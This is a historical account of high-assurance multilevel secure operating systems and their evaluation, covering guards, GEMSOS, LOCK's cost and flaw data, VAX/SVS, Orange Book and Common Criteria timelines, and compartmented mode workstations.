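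Multilevel systems are especially well suited to serve as guards between networks. The XTS-400 could connect to as many as 17 networks, each with its own label. In a guard between a Secret and an Unclassified network, the program that receives files on the Secret side runs at Secret, so it cannot write to the Unclassified side even if an attacker takes it over. Only the checking program is exempt from the star property, and every file has to go through it. The buyer can then concentrate on examining that program, which needs separate approval because the XTS-400's certificates did not cover software that customers added.

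A guard also avoids much of what made labels awkward on Multics. It runs a few programs written or adapted for it, and nobody uses it to read mail or edit documents. STOP's resemblance to Linux makes adapting programs easier. The customer is usually an agency that has to buy an approved product to connect the two networks. Defence Online (2019) reported that BAE had designed XTS Guard 7 around the NSA's "Raise the Bar" rules for such products, and BAE says the guard is on the government's list of approved products.

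The only public indication of how many are in use comes from the vendor, BAE Systems, which reports "hundreds of deployments" of XTS Guard with American agencies, allies and foreign militaries. It does not name any sites or say whether the figure includes retired machines. If the figure is right, it is respectable for a guard but tiny for an operating system. Even in this market, STOP is not the only option, because BAE Systems also sells a hardened version of Red Hat Linux. The company's *Cybersecurity products portfolio* lists both systems as hosts for the XTS Diode's software.

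### GEMSOS and Intel's rings

Roger Schell developed GEMSOS in the mid-1980s. It needed no equivalent of the SPM because Intel had built similar checks into the 80286, a processor for personal computers that divided memory into segments and had four privilege levels. Two of the processor's designers later wrote that Multics had inspired this protection. Schell had advised Intel on it, according to Aesec's *Operating System Security Advantages of GEMSOS™ Security Kernel Over Other Kernels* (2017). Aesec now owns GEMSOS, and Schell worked there.

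Landwehr and colleagues, who had no stake in GEMSOS, examined the 80286 in the same study as SCOMP. The chip checked privilege, type of access and segment size at every memory reference. It also had an instruction that let a privileged routine mark an address as coming from a less privileged caller, which stopped the caller from using the routine's rights. They found nothing in the design that would prevent building a secure system on it.

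GEMSOS used the most privileged level for its kernel and the others to separate the software above it. Aesec's 2010 product sheet, *GEMSOS Security Kernel RTOS*, describes a kernel of 14 layers, each depending only on those below it. Device drivers can run outside the trusted computing base. The kernel can use up to eight processors at once and start from a memory chip on a machine with no disk, which makes it suitable for specialized equipment.

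The NCSC evaluated GEMSOS as part of the Gemini Trusted Network Processor and rated the product A1 in 1994. The rating was for an "M-component", the evaluators' term for a part of a network that enforces only mandatory controls. Customers add other software on top to provide discretionary permissions, the file system and most auditing. SCOMP's rating covered a complete operating system with both mandatory and discretionary access control. GEMSOS depends on Intel's older 32-bit mode because processors in 64-bit mode ignore most segment limits.

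### BLACKER and the other claimed deployments

BLACKER encrypted traffic between computers on the Defense Data Network, the Pentagon's packet network of the 1980s. Aesec claims that the NSA used GEMSOS in BLACKER to manage and distribute the encryption keys, inside special NSA hardware. Clark Weissman, BLACKER's lead security developer, confirms in an article with Levin that BLACKER had A1 certification. Weissman and Levin also list GEMSOS as one of the few accredited platforms for high-assurance multilevel work, but they do not say that BLACKER used it, so that claim depends on Aesec alone.

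Weissman and Levin also give an example from BLACKER of a problem that formal proof revealed. The customer wanted a way to suspend the Bell-LaPadula rules in an emergency and restore them afterwards, and the developers thought this was harmless. The change made the security theorems impossible to prove, and the project stopped until the developers found a solution. They allowed discretionary permissions to be relaxed in an emergency, but never the labels, and this was enough for the people who ran the network.

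Aesec lists two other deployments. The British Ministry of Defence used GEMSOS in guards for CHOTS, its office computer system, and the Pentagon used it in a front-end processor that connected users to IBM mainframes at different classifications. Aesec gives no dates, numbers of machines or customer statements for either. Both are plausible uses for such a kernel, and in both GEMSOS would have run between systems rather than on users' everyday computers.

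Schell's broadest claim is that at least six operating systems built on security kernels ran for years with hostile governments as adversaries "without a single reported security patch". He had helped create several of them and was selling one. The absence of reported patches is weak evidence of security, because the products had few users and their customers had reasons to keep any flaw secret. It would be stronger evidence if independent researchers had been able to buy and attack these systems, as they do with Windows and Linux.

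Aesec was still marketing GEMSOS in 2017, and it lists a talk promoting security kernels at a university in Rochester, New York, in December 2023. Weissman and his colleagues at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman spent seven years on an intended successor to BLACKER, an encryption gateway that would keep traffic of different classifications apart on one network. They had built and tested it and had begun the Common Criteria evaluation when management withdrew the funding on the grounds that there was no market for the product.

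## What did high assurance cost in labor and speed?

At a computer conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the NSA estimated that a properly designed supervisor program would probably cost at most 10 percent more than one barely adequate for running several users' programs at once (quoted in MacKenzie and Pottinger, *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, 1997). Two later attempts at class A1 left enough evidence to test his estimate: LOCK, which Honeywell began for the NCSC in 1987, and a security kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation developed for its VAX computers during the 1980s.

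### How LOCK worked

In LOCK, the Logical Coprocessing Kernel, a separate computer called SIDEARM controlled access to files. When a process on the main machine tried to open a file, the machine sent the request to SIDEARM through shared memory. SIDEARM held the master copies of all labels and permissions, made the decision, and usually wrote the audit record, while other processes kept running on the main machine. A malicious program on the main machine would have had trouble corrupting the decisions because the code and data behind them were on different hardware.

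Users worked in a version of Unix called LOCK/ix, which ran outside the TCB. Each user had a separate private copy for each security level he or she worked at. Even the Unix superuser, who can normally override every permission, was subject to SIDEARM's decisions. LOCK also had a mandatory mechanism called *type enforcement*, which sorted programs into domains and data into types and used a fixed table to determine what each domain could do with each type. The TCB contained 115,887 lines of C, but fewer than 1,000 ran in the processor's most privileged mode.

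### Where the hours went

Smith (2001), in *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, compiled the project's costs from its timesheets. Federal contract rules required Honeywell, and later its spin-off Secure Computing Corporation, to record hours against more than 318 tasks, and defense auditors checked the records. Smith worked for Secure Computing and assigned each task to a category himself, but senior project staff reviewed his choices. The recorded hours are probably as reliable as any figures from this field.

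| Activity, 1987–1992 | Hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System requirements, specifications and engineering management | 28,848 | 14% |
| TCB design, coding and unit testing | 64,448 | 30% |
| Formal specification of the TCB | 21,635 | 10% |
| Matching the specification to the code | 9,217 | 4% |
| Proofs and covert channel analysis | 6,729 | 3% |
| LOCK/ix | 18,250 | 9% |
| Encryption software | 19,490 | 9% |
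| Analysis for government approval of the encryption | 6,582 | 3% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 27,395 | 13% |
| Configuration management | 8,797 | 4% |
| Total | 211,391 | |

The first row of the table includes work on system manuals and plans. The table omits another 33,650 hours of general management and hardware work, which include the user manuals. At 1,800 working hours a year, the table's total is about 117 person-years, or about 23 people working full time for five years. The whole program cost about $23 million.

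The high-assurance tasks, including those for encryption, added 26 percent to the labor for the rest of the software. For the TCB alone, which is the closest match to Peters's supervisor program, formal work added 58 percent. Smith thinks that figure may be somewhat high, because he could not allocate a share of system engineering and final testing to the TCB. But it leaves out the A1 evaluation, which Secure Computing, then a new and struggling company, could not afford to risk.

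### What the mathematicians did

The assurance team wrote two descriptions in Gypsy, a specification language that came with a theorem prover. One described the security policy, and the other described the behavior of every function the TCB offered to programs. The team then proved that the second was consistent with the first.

The two descriptions took 13,219 lines. Another 20,676 lines were lemmas, intermediate results that the prover needed but human readers did not. The computations ran so long that one mathematician used three machines at once to check three proofs. Some people also doubted that the prover was sound, and its proofs were too long to check by hand. The team had more success with proofs in the style of a mathematics journal. These skipped obvious steps and gave readers a better idea of why the system was secure, but readers could miss an error.

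None of these proofs covered the C code. The team tried to specify the code in Gypsy as well, but the result was too complex for the tool. Proving the code would also have taken far more labor. On an earlier Gypsy project, a program of just over 4,000 lines, highly trained specialists verified an estimated two to six lines per working day, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. At that rate, code proofs for LOCK's TCB would have taken 86 to 258 person-years, compared with 21 person-years for all the formal work done on the TCB.

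### Which activities found the flaws

Smith also recorded how the project found each flaw in LOCK's multilevel security. The hours in this table cover only activities that could have revealed such flaws.

| Activity | Share of multilevel flaws found | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| System specifications | 21% | 14,866 | 19% |
| Formal specification | 25% | 21,635 | 27% |
| Matching specification to code | 18% | 9,217 | 12% |
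| Proofs | 25% | 6,729 | 8% |
| Integration, testing and debugging | 11% | 27,395 | 34% |

The three formal activities found 68 percent of the flaws in 47 percent of the time. The apparent efficiency of proofs leaves out the work of writing the specification, which has to come first. Because the project ran proofs and coding in parallel to save time, the proofs exposed design errors after the programmers had essentially finished, and those errors required larger changes than ordinary bugs did.

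Testing did badly partly because the LOCK project did little of it. LOCK began as research, and formal work got priority for money and staff. The team never systematically tested every possible access among a set of security levels. LOCK's successor project did, and found numerous flaws in the multilevel mechanisms whose design LOCK's proofs had covered.

### The Standard Mail Guard

That successor was the Standard Mail Guard, which passed e-mail between Secret and unclassified military networks. A user on the Secret side had to review each outgoing message and confirm it was unclassified. Secure Computing spent about two years and $9 million turning LOCK into this product and installed the first one in 1994. About half the development effort went into making LOCK faster and more reliable, because the formally assured original was too unreliable for serious use.

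Over 90 days, Smith's colleagues tracked about 205 flaws that the developers, testers and assurance team found in the guard. The assurance team found 39 of them, or 19 percent, with a third to a half as much effort as the testers. Only 24 of the 205 flaws, or 12 percent, concerned multilevel security (Smith's abstract gives 14 percent). The rest could crash the guard or make it misbehave in other ways, and nobody had asked the assurance team to look for those. Smith concludes that the assurance team found fewer flaws for its effort than the testers. The size of the difference can't be calculated from his published figures because they do not separate the testers' finds from the developers'.

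The guard's mail software had to move messages between levels, so it bypassed LOCK's label rules as a trusted subject. The proofs for the first release therefore showed only that the system enforced the rules except where privileged software ignored them, and the risk of a leak was mainly in that software. In later releases, the team extended the formal policy to describe how the guard should behave, which made the proofs relevant again.

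In *TCSEC*, the notes for a conference talk, Smith (2013) reports that Roger Schell told him LOCK's numbers were completely different from what Schell had seen on other A1 projects, notably BLACKER. Schell concluded that the LOCK project had not followed the A1 process correctly. Smith rejected this, pointing out that Schell had no documentation for the comparison and that peer-reviewed publications about LOCK contradicted him.

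Schell has a point about completeness. Smith himself says the team only partly matched LOCK's specification to its code, finishing the data structures and two TCB services. LOCK also never underwent independent security testing. BLACKER completed its evaluation in 1991, and MacKenzie and Pottinger describe closer cooperation between its teams. The programmers took classes in the formal notation, and the formal team learned the programming tools and checked design documents and code. Such a project may well have found different flaws at different stages, but without BLACKER's figures nobody can tell whether its formal work was more productive. Even if it was, the guard's main lesson would still hold, because formal work finds violations only of the properties that someone has specified.

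### A virtual machine monitor for the VAX

Digital wanted an A1 system that could run the software its customers already had. A conventional kernel would have needed an emulator for VMS, Digital's main operating system. Karger, Zurko and colleagues explain in *A VMM Security Kernel for the VAX Architecture* that the emulator would have cost about as much to develop as VMS itself. Digital would also have had to update it whenever VMS changed, and write another emulator for Unix.

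Digital built VAX/SVS, a *virtual machine monitor*, which is a program that divides one computer into several simulated ones (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*). Each virtual machine had one label and ran a whole copy of VMS or of ULTRIX, Digital's Unix. A user logged in to the monitor through a trusted path and asked to connect to a particular virtual machine. An attacker who took over the operating system in that machine could at worst affect other virtual machines that shared its disks, and the monitor controlled that sharing by label. The monitor had to imitate only the VAX hardware, which was simpler than VMS and changed less often.

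Imitating the VAX was still difficult because a monitor has to intercept every instruction that reveals or changes the processor's privileged state, and the VAX let ordinary programs execute several of these freely. Digital changed the microcode, the built-in program that controls the processor, to add a bit indicating that a virtual machine was running. When the bit was on, those instructions either passed control to the kernel or returned the virtual machine's values instead of the real ones.

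The VAX also had too few privilege modes. It had four, called kernel, executive, supervisor and user in decreasing order of privilege. VMS used all four, but the security kernel needed kernel mode for itself. The designers therefore ran both the virtual kernel mode and the virtual executive mode in the real executive mode, a technique they called *ring compression*. This removed the barrier between those two modes inside a virtual machine. VMS lost little protection, because it already let any program in executive mode switch to kernel mode. ULTRIX was unaffected because it did not use executive mode.

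The finished kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements, according to MacKenzie and Pottinger. By 1990 the developers were doing all their work on it. About 40 engineers and managers were logged in to one VAX 8800 on a typical day, which gives a rough idea of the team's size. Karger and colleagues called the response time adequate. The developers had good reason to notice if the system was slow, since they had to meet deadlines on it, but "adequate" is not a measure of how much of an ordinary VAX's speed remained.

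### Label checks and kernel structure

The government wanted LOCK to run at least 80 percent as fast as a comparable Unix system, and after a series of improvements it reached about 97 percent on a commercial Unix benchmark. Smith compared it with the hardware vendor's own Unix on a machine with one processor, whereas LOCK also had the SIDEARM processor. The result therefore shows that a builder willing to add hardware could avoid most of the slowdown, but not how much the same checks would have slowed a single-processor machine.

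Comparing labels is a small part of the work. To test dominance with 64 categories, a computer compares two level numbers and performs a few logical operations on one or two words of memory. LOCK made its access decision when a process opened a file, and Multics did so when a process first asked for a segment, so neither had to make a new decision at every read. On the VAX, a virtual disk was a single object with one label, however many files it held.

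Dividing an operating system into a kernel and untrusted parts slows it down more than labels do, because programs cross the boundary constantly. Multics already had labels when Project Guardian restructured it, and the prototypes were noticeably slower, so the restructuring must have caused the slowdown. The VAX kernel had to intercept privileged instructions even when every virtual machine had the same label.

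Designers could reduce the slowdown by having programs enter the kernel less often. VAX programs normally controlled a disk or printer by reading and writing special memory addresses, and to imitate this exactly, the kernel would have had to handle every one of those instructions. Digital instead wrote new device drivers for VMS and ULTRIX that prepared a whole request in memory and then called the kernel once. This work took a few engineer-years, about as much as supporting a new VAX model usually did.

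### Why Digital cancelled it

Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a working prototype by 1984, but the full external field test did not begin until late 1989. Although the developers called the test highly successful, Steve Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the project in 1990. He told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the market was too small and that cancelling was better business than shipping an unprofitable product.

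Several things had shrunk that market. The kernel ran on VAX models that were by then slow and expensive compared with newer ones. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual local network, and customers in the field test complained. Export rules for B3 and A1 systems would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. Above all, customers were moving from shared computers to workstations. Digital had plans to deal with these problems but did not expect sales to cover the cost of the work.

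Some of Lipner's colleagues thought there were enough potential users. They were also confident of an A1 rating, although they never completed the formal specification it required. Digital never offered the kernel for sale, so neither belief was tested. Honeywell's experience with SCOMP supports Lipner's view. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of the original version and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5 percent over B3. The company dropped the formal work and settled for B3, which was an easy decision if that work would have added anything like the 58 percent it added to the cost of LOCK's TCB.

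### The price of a verified line

Proof tools have improved greatly since Gypsy. The best-known result is seL4, a small kernel that isolates the programs running on it. Researchers at NICTA, an Australian institute, proved that its compiled machine code matches its specification, and that the specification enforces confidentiality and integrity. The proofs assume that the hardware works as modeled, but they go much further than the design proofs of A1.

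*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) reports a cost of $362 per line of code for the correctness proof and $78 for the security proofs. Part of this money went to learning and new techniques, and the paper estimates that a similar project could by then have been done for about $200 per line, roughly the cost of developing comparable software without high assurance. It compares these figures with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a system at EAL6, which requires weaker evidence.

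The comparison favors seL4 more than it should. The $1,000 covers design, programming and certification, while the $440 for seL4 covers proofs. The white paper also came from NICTA and General Dynamics, which planned to put seL4 into products, and the $200 was a forecast. Spreading LOCK's $23 million evenly over all recorded hours gives a cost for its formal work of about $30 per line of the TCB, in dollars of around 1990. Without adjusting for inflation, the seL4 proofs cost over fourteen times as much per line, but unlike LOCK's, they covered the running code.

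The total cost of proofs depends more on the amount of code than on the price per line. At $440 a line, proofs for a TCB as large as LOCK's would cost about $51 million. At $200 a line, they would cost $23 million, as much as the entire LOCK program. Both estimates assume that people rather than AI systems write the proofs, and that the cost rises only in proportion to the amount of code. Potts and colleagues therefore recommend verifying a small kernel and a few trusted components, at most a few tens of thousands of lines in total, and leaving the rest of a million-line system unverified. The kernel must then confine the unverified code so that it cannot violate the security policy even if it is malicious.

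## How long did evaluation take, and how old was the evaluated version?

SCOMP and Multics each spent more than two years in evaluation. The Multics evaluation ran from December 1982 to the summer of 1985, and the final report appeared the same month the company cancelled the product. A rating covered one software release on one kind of hardware, so a vendor that kept improving its product while it waited could end up selling a newer version than the one evaluated.

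### From first visit to rating

The NCSC did not charge for evaluations, as Schaefer notes, but the vendor paid for everything on its own side. It wrote the documents and tests, taught the evaluators how the product worked inside, and repaired the flaws they found. The evaluators were government employees and staff from contractors such as MITRE. By the early 1990s they worked in four phases:

| Phase | Evaluators | Their work | State of the product |
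|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary technical review | 2–3 | Visit the vendor, judge whether the architecture could reach the target class, write 20–40 pages | Ideally still in planning |
| Vendor assistance | 3–5 | Advise on how design choices might affect the rating; look over manuals and test plans | Design and coding under way |
| Design analysis | 5–8 | Take the vendor's training course, check every document, write a 100–200 page assessment | Design frozen, coding complete |
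| Formal evaluation | The same team | Run the vendor's tests and their own; from B2 upward, read code and attempt break-ins; write the final report | One release, changed only to repair flaws |

A review board of senior specialists questioned the team before the formal phase and again about its tests. The NCSC did not announce the product and its target class until the formal phase began. After the rating, it added the product to the Evaluated Products List, which government buyers consulted.

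The schedule suited a vendor that brought in the NCSC while still planning a product. Multics had been in use for a decade, so the evaluators often asked Honeywell to change things that its customers already relied on.

### The Multics evaluation

Van Vleck collected recollections from both sides of the Multics evaluation. The most detailed come from Olin Sibert, a Multics specialist who taught the evaluators about the system and then joined them as a consultant. He says the evaluators at first dealt only with Honeywell's federal sales organization, which had nothing to do with developing Multics. The work sped up once he explained who wrote the software.

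Penetration testing ran from February to July 1984. The team spent the first day at MITRE listing ways Multics might fail. Sibert, who had been confident that the team would find nothing serious, wrote an attack that evening based on one of them. Multics users could create links, which were directory entries that held up to 168 characters of path name. Sibert put a fake directory entry in those characters and got ring 0 to treat it as genuine, which let him create his own entry point into ring 0. He demonstrated the attack to the team the next day.

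Another flaw was in a ring 0 routine that took a ring number from its caller and used it as a table index. The routine checked whether the number was too low but not whether it was too high, so a caller could overwrite other data that ring 0 kept for the process.

According to the final report, the team listed 106 possible flaws, explored 84 and confirmed 70. Three quarters of the confirmed flaws were not exploitable, and none was a design error. Sibert remembers five flaws that gave an attacker control of the whole system and about a dozen minor ones. His total of about 17 matches the report if he was counting only exploitable flaws, which were a quarter of the 70. The search took one to two person-years, and every flaw required the attacker to be a logged-in user. The evaluation did not cover the network software.

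Any of the five critical flaws would have let an attacker bypass the labels, because ring 0 enforced them. The flaws did not disqualify Multics. Schaefer, then the NCSC's chief scientist, recalls that senior staff had expected more than one attack to succeed against a B2 Multics. Honeywell corrected all the non-trivial flaws in release MR11.0. The team sometimes reran its attacks on the repaired system but did not retest it systematically, because most of the repairs were simple.

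Sibert thought the missing features were more serious than the break-ins. Multics did not record successful accesses in its audit trail and did not adequately control administrators' roles. Honeywell also lacked functional tests for security features, proper configuration management and much of the design documentation. While adding audit records, its developers found so many problems in the software for shared message queues that they rewrote it to put all the access checks in one module.

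The Multics design documents also did not connect the system to the Bell-LaPadula model, although they cited it. David Bell, who by then worked at the NSA, noticed this when he read them and drew up a list matching each function of the trusted computing base to rules in his model. Honeywell's developers corrected the list, removing functions that programs could not call from outside and adding others they had overlooked.

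Dealing with covert channels also took work. One developer wrote a program that sent data from Top Secret processes to Unclassified ones at up to roughly 110 bits per second, slightly above the rate that the Orange Book considered high. Honeywell added a mechanism that slowed the system when it detected someone using a known channel.

The evaluators ran functional tests in the summer of 1985 and found about 72 more flaws, most of them not exploitable. Van Vleck dates the rating to September 1, while Sibert remembers July. The rating depended partly on Honeywell's promises to finish tests and documents later. The NCSC's *Final Evaluation Report, Honeywell Information Systems, Multics MR11.0* is dated June 1, 1986, although its serial number belongs to 1985. Honeywell cancelled Multics that month, closed the laboratory that had developed it, and never finished the promised tests and documents.

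### Why evaluators and vendors disagreed

Much of the delay came from the wording of the Orange Book. The people who wrote it had worked together for years and shared a vocabulary, but the evaluators who applied it had not written it. Lipner gives the example of class C2, which required access controls on "named objects" such as files and programs. Evaluators and vendors disagreed about whether named objects included the channels programs use to send each other messages. If they did, the vendor had to add permissions and audit records to every channel.

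The NCSC at first asked the authors what they had meant, but Schaefer, one of them, says they often disagreed. One dispute was over when to erase leftover data in memory. Some people argued that a system had to erase a page as soon as a program released it, and others that it could wait until just before giving the page to another program. Both methods keep the old data from the next user, but a vendor might have had to rewrite its memory management to switch from one to the other.

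Evaluators recorded their decisions as precedents. A proposed interpretation went through rounds of comment and revision that took weeks, months or sometimes years. Meanwhile, the vendor had to choose a design without knowing whether the NCSC would accept it. Schaefer says some vendors gave up because their hardware became obsolete while they waited. He also had to press NCSC management to break deadlocks in two evaluations, one for A1 and one for B2.

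IBM's RACF received a C1 instead of the expected C2, which was an early warning to vendors. Lipner attributes the result to leftover data, which he says IBM's engineers thought would take too much computer time to erase. Schaefer blames a switch that let customers turn off auditing to make the system faster. Both explanations may be correct. ACF2, a competing product, controlled leftover data and received its C2 at about the same time.

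For C2 and B1, the Orange Book seemed to require only two manuals, test records and a fairly short account of the design. By the mid-1980s evaluators also wanted detailed design documents, because they could not understand the product without them. According to Lipner, vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but gave the programmers no guidance.

A former vendor employee told Lipner about an unusual system whose trusted software ran alone on a dedicated microcomputer. The evaluators made the company write an additional tool to display access rights in a form the evaluators could follow. They also insisted that the company protect the trusted software on a separate administrative computer from untrusted programs, although that computer ran no untrusted programs.

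Precedents tended to add requirements, a pattern that participants called *criteria creep*. Earl Boebert, who had persuaded Honeywell to put Multics through evaluation, explains the problem in Van Vleck's history. In his hypothetical example, one company passes in 1981 under that year's interpretations. By 1983 attackers have improved and evaluators interpret the same criteria more strictly, so a competitor has to spend more to earn the same rating. The NCSC would have approved obsolete protection if it had frozen its interpretations, but applying new ones to everybody would have forced the first company to pay again. Boebert believes this dilemma caused the whole evaluation scheme to fail.

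Most accounts of this history come from vendors and senior NCSC staff, who tend to blame the evaluators. Sibert points out that the evaluators had been given the Orange Book and applied it as written. He adds that senior staff often remembered an idealized version of a product and were surprised to learn what was missing. The Multics evaluation supports him, since it was held up mostly because Multics clearly lacked things the Orange Book plainly required. His argument is less convincing for C2 and B1 products, where evaluators demanded documents that the Orange Book did not clearly require.

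### How many products finished

Lipner counted every completed Orange Book evaluation from 1984 to 1998:

| Class | Evaluations completed |
|---|---|
| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |
| Total | 76 |

The NCSC completed only 35 of these evaluations in the first ten years. It completed another 28 in 1994 and 1995, and the last 13 from 1996 to 1998. The rush was probably already under way in mid-1992, when 30 products were in the three phases after preliminary review. It came after the government had told agencies to use C2 systems for national security information.

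Fifteen evaluations were at B2 or above, but they covered fewer than fifteen operating systems because Lipner's figures include network components, a few databases and repeat evaluations of new versions. SCOMP's successors account for several entries, and Trusted Information Systems, a security company, put its Secure Xenix through B2 evaluation twice. In 1990, Multics and SCOMP were still the only general-purpose operating systems rated B2 or higher.

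Smith studied American and foreign evaluations from 1984 to 2006 and found that very few products changed their level, although the NCSC had planned on products moving up from class to class. Limited demand explains part of this, since a company had little reason to start another long evaluation for a small market.

The shortage of rated products also made it harder to create demand. Schaefer describes an Air Force purchase that called for a B2 or equivalent operating system. The procurement officer rejected the requirement as anticompetitive because only Multics could meet it in time.

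### The lag between rated and current versions

The dates and versions for four products show what the ratings covered. A dash marks an uncertain start date.

| Product | Evaluation began | Rating or final report | What the NCSC rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOMP | Summer 1982 (application) | Rating, December 1984 | STOP 2.1 |
| Multics | December 1982 | Rating, July or September 1985 | MR11.0 |
| AT&T System V/MLS | — | Report, October 1989 | Release 1.1.2 on UNIX System V Release 3.1.1 |
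| Gemini Trusted Network Processor | — | Rating, 1994 | GEMSOS kernel, for mandatory controls only |

The entry for AT&T's product, a Unix with labels, comes from the NCSC's *Final Evaluation Report of American Telephone and Telegraph System V/MLS Release 1.1.2* (1989). The rating covered only a specific release of the product running on a specific release of Unix. These dates do not establish what each vendor was selling when its product was rated. Schaefer says that after a long evaluation, the rated version was typically several maintenance releases behind the one on the market.

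Honeywell avoided most of this lag by seeking the rating for a release it had not yet shipped. *Multics Technical Bulletin MTB-662*, a company memo written during the penetration tests, records the intention to make the rating apply to MR11 and to put all the required changes into that release. The NCSC was supposed to freeze a product before the main evaluation, but Sibert says that Multics and nearly every other product kept changing as new problems came up. These changes kept the rated version current but made more work for the evaluators.

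Every later release raised the problem again, because under the rules even a minor revision needed a new evaluation to keep the rating. A customer could either run the rated release without the latest repairs or install them and no longer have the exact configuration that the NCSC had approved. When Honeywell wrote its memo in 1984, the NCSC had not yet decided how to handle new releases.

In 1987 the NCSC introduced the Ratings Maintenance Phase, or RAMP, which moved much of the work to the vendor:

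1. During the first evaluation, the vendor submitted a plan for tracking every change to the hardware, software and documents.
2. The NCSC trained some of the vendor's employees as security analysts.
3. For each new release, those analysts decided which changes affected security, extended the tests to cover them and ran the tests.
4. They presented the results to the NCSC's review board, which could extend the rating to the new release.

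The NCSC could inspect the vendor's records at any time. RAMP spared vendors a complete new evaluation for each release, but it covered only classes C1 to B1, which excluded the systems with the strongest evidence behind them. Schaefer says that during his time at the NCSC nobody could agree on how to apply it at B2 or above, and the NCSC still had not extended it to those classes in 1992. At B2, a small change to shared storage could open a new covert channel, and checking for one meant repeating part of the original analysis. Nobody seems to have published figures on how much RAMP reduced the lag in the lower classes.

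Maintaining Multics's B2 rating involved several checks on each change to security code. Other developers reviewed the change as usual. People with special B2 training then audited it separately, and testers ran a security test suite and had the output checked. Honeywell and MIT then used the changed code daily before customers received it. Gary Dixon, who ran these reviews for about two years after the cancellation, told Van Vleck that the separate audits found very few problems but made every change more expensive.

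### Time and cost under the Common Criteria

The NCSC evaluated only American products. Other countries set up their own schemes, so a vendor that wanted to sell on both sides of the Atlantic often had to have its product evaluated twice. The Common Criteria removed much of this duplication, because participating countries accept each other's certificates up to an agreed level.

The new scheme also changed who paid for evaluation. *Information Assurance* (2006), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the American version. Vendors hired one of ten accredited commercial laboratories and negotiated the price. The NSA managed the body that checked the laboratory's results and issued the certificate. GAO found that a vendor might pay less if only a few modules of its product handled security, because the laboratory could examine less of the code.

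Smith gives GAO's range for EAL4, the most common of the middle levels, as $150,000 and 9 months to $350,000 and 25 months. The upper figure is about 1.5 percent of the $23 million spent on LOCK, without adjusting for inflation. For a large company whose product changed every year, the delay was probably a bigger obstacle than the fee. The longest EAL4 evaluations came within about six months of the time Multics had needed for B2, although EAL4 requires less evidence.

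Daniel Kent, a Cisco manager, gave a similar estimate in Nextgov's *GAO* (2006), a news story about the audit. He said that evaluations commonly took 10 to 18 months, that six months should be the limit, and that a product could be obsolete by the time it was approved. Kent had an interest in a faster process because Cisco sold products that needed certificates. But GAO also found that agencies often could not get the products they wanted from the certified list, or could get only older versions.

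Vendors could again ask the authorities to check only what had changed in a new release instead of re-evaluating the whole product. The lag agencies reported suggests this did not solve the problem, though GAO did not measure how many vendors used the option.

Smith counted 200 to 300 evaluations a year worldwide from 2007 to 2013, against 76 in the whole history of the Orange Book. Many of these covered smart cards and other specialized products, and few were above EAL4. Some companies budgeted for the expense and kept having products evaluated, while many others stopped after one evaluation. Smith estimated that only 3 to 6 percent of the products reviewed in security magazines in 2003 and 2004 had been evaluated. The share was about 20 percent for firewalls.

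GAO could not establish how much security the certificates provided. Vendors and laboratories told GAO that evaluations uncovered flaws and improved development practices, but the American scheme had no measures of its effectiveness. A certificate meant that a product met its vendor's claims. Lipner says that by the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding security holes in evaluated products as easily as in unevaluated ones.

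The participating governments eventually decided that detailed study of design documents had brought no benefit, and replaced it with narrower lists of features and tests. In 2014 the American scheme extended this approach to operating systems. The change removed much of the paperwork that had slowed evaluations since the 1980s, but it also removed the close study of design that had distinguished the higher Orange Book classes.

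## How were labels carried to the screen and across the network?

A Multics user worked at one level at a time and had to start a new process to change levels. This was tolerable on a terminal that only printed text. The Bell Labs paper *Secure Multi-Level Windowing in a B1 Certifiable Secure UNIX (R) Operating System* (1989) explains that until the late 1980s, designers connected multilevel systems only to such "dumb" terminals because they assumed that a terminal with its own processor was insecure. But intelligence agencies wanted the new commercial workstations, which had their own processors and could show several windows at once.

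The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) believed workstations could greatly improve its analysts' systems if they could be connected securely, according to *Compartmented Model Workstation* (Cummings, Fullan and colleagues, 1987). At the DIA's request, MITRE began the compartmented mode workstation (CMW) project. Its main goal was to set out the security requirements for workstations that process highly classified intelligence, according to *Compartmented mode workstation* (Berger, Picciotto and colleagues, 1990). MITRE also built a prototype to show that a workstation could meet the requirements and still be useful.

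"Compartment" is the intelligence agencies' word for a category. Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005) distinguishes "system high" operation, in which every user has a clearance for all the data, from multilevel operation, in which some users do not. In compartmented mode, which lies between them, every user holds the highest clearance, but not every user has access to every compartment. People in the trade called a compartmented mode workstation (CMW) "B1-plus", according to Nextgov's *Compartmented Mode Workstations still in demand for secure applications* (1996). It had the features of class B1, some from higher classes, such as the trusted path, and others that prospective users had asked for. George Liddle of Hewlett-Packard said that on an ordinary B1 system with windows, all the windows had to be at the same level.

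### Sensitivity labels and information labels

A CMW gave each file and process two labels. The *sensitivity label* was the kind Multics had used, and the system checked only this label when deciding whether to allow access. The *information label* described what the file or process actually contained and rose, or "floated", as more sensitive material came in.

Suppose an analyst opens an editor at Top Secret with compartments A and B:

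1. She creates an empty file. Its sensitivity label is (Top Secret, {A, B}), the same as the editor's, and its information label is Unclassified.
2. She copies in a paragraph from a Secret report in compartment A. The information label rises to (Secret, {A}).
3. She adds a sentence from a Confidential file in compartment B. The information label becomes (Secret, {A, B}).

The sensitivity label never changes, so only people with a Top Secret clearance and access to both compartments can open the file. But an officer deciding whether to release it can see that it should contain nothing above Secret.

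The DIA issued standard labeling software so that every vendor's workstation would handle labels the same way. Sun Microsystems' *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* (1997) reprints the DIA's manual, which John Woodward of MITRE wrote. Each site listed its classifications and marking words, and the bits that represented them, in an *encodings file*. A workstation combined two information labels by taking the higher classification and keeping every bit that was on in either label.

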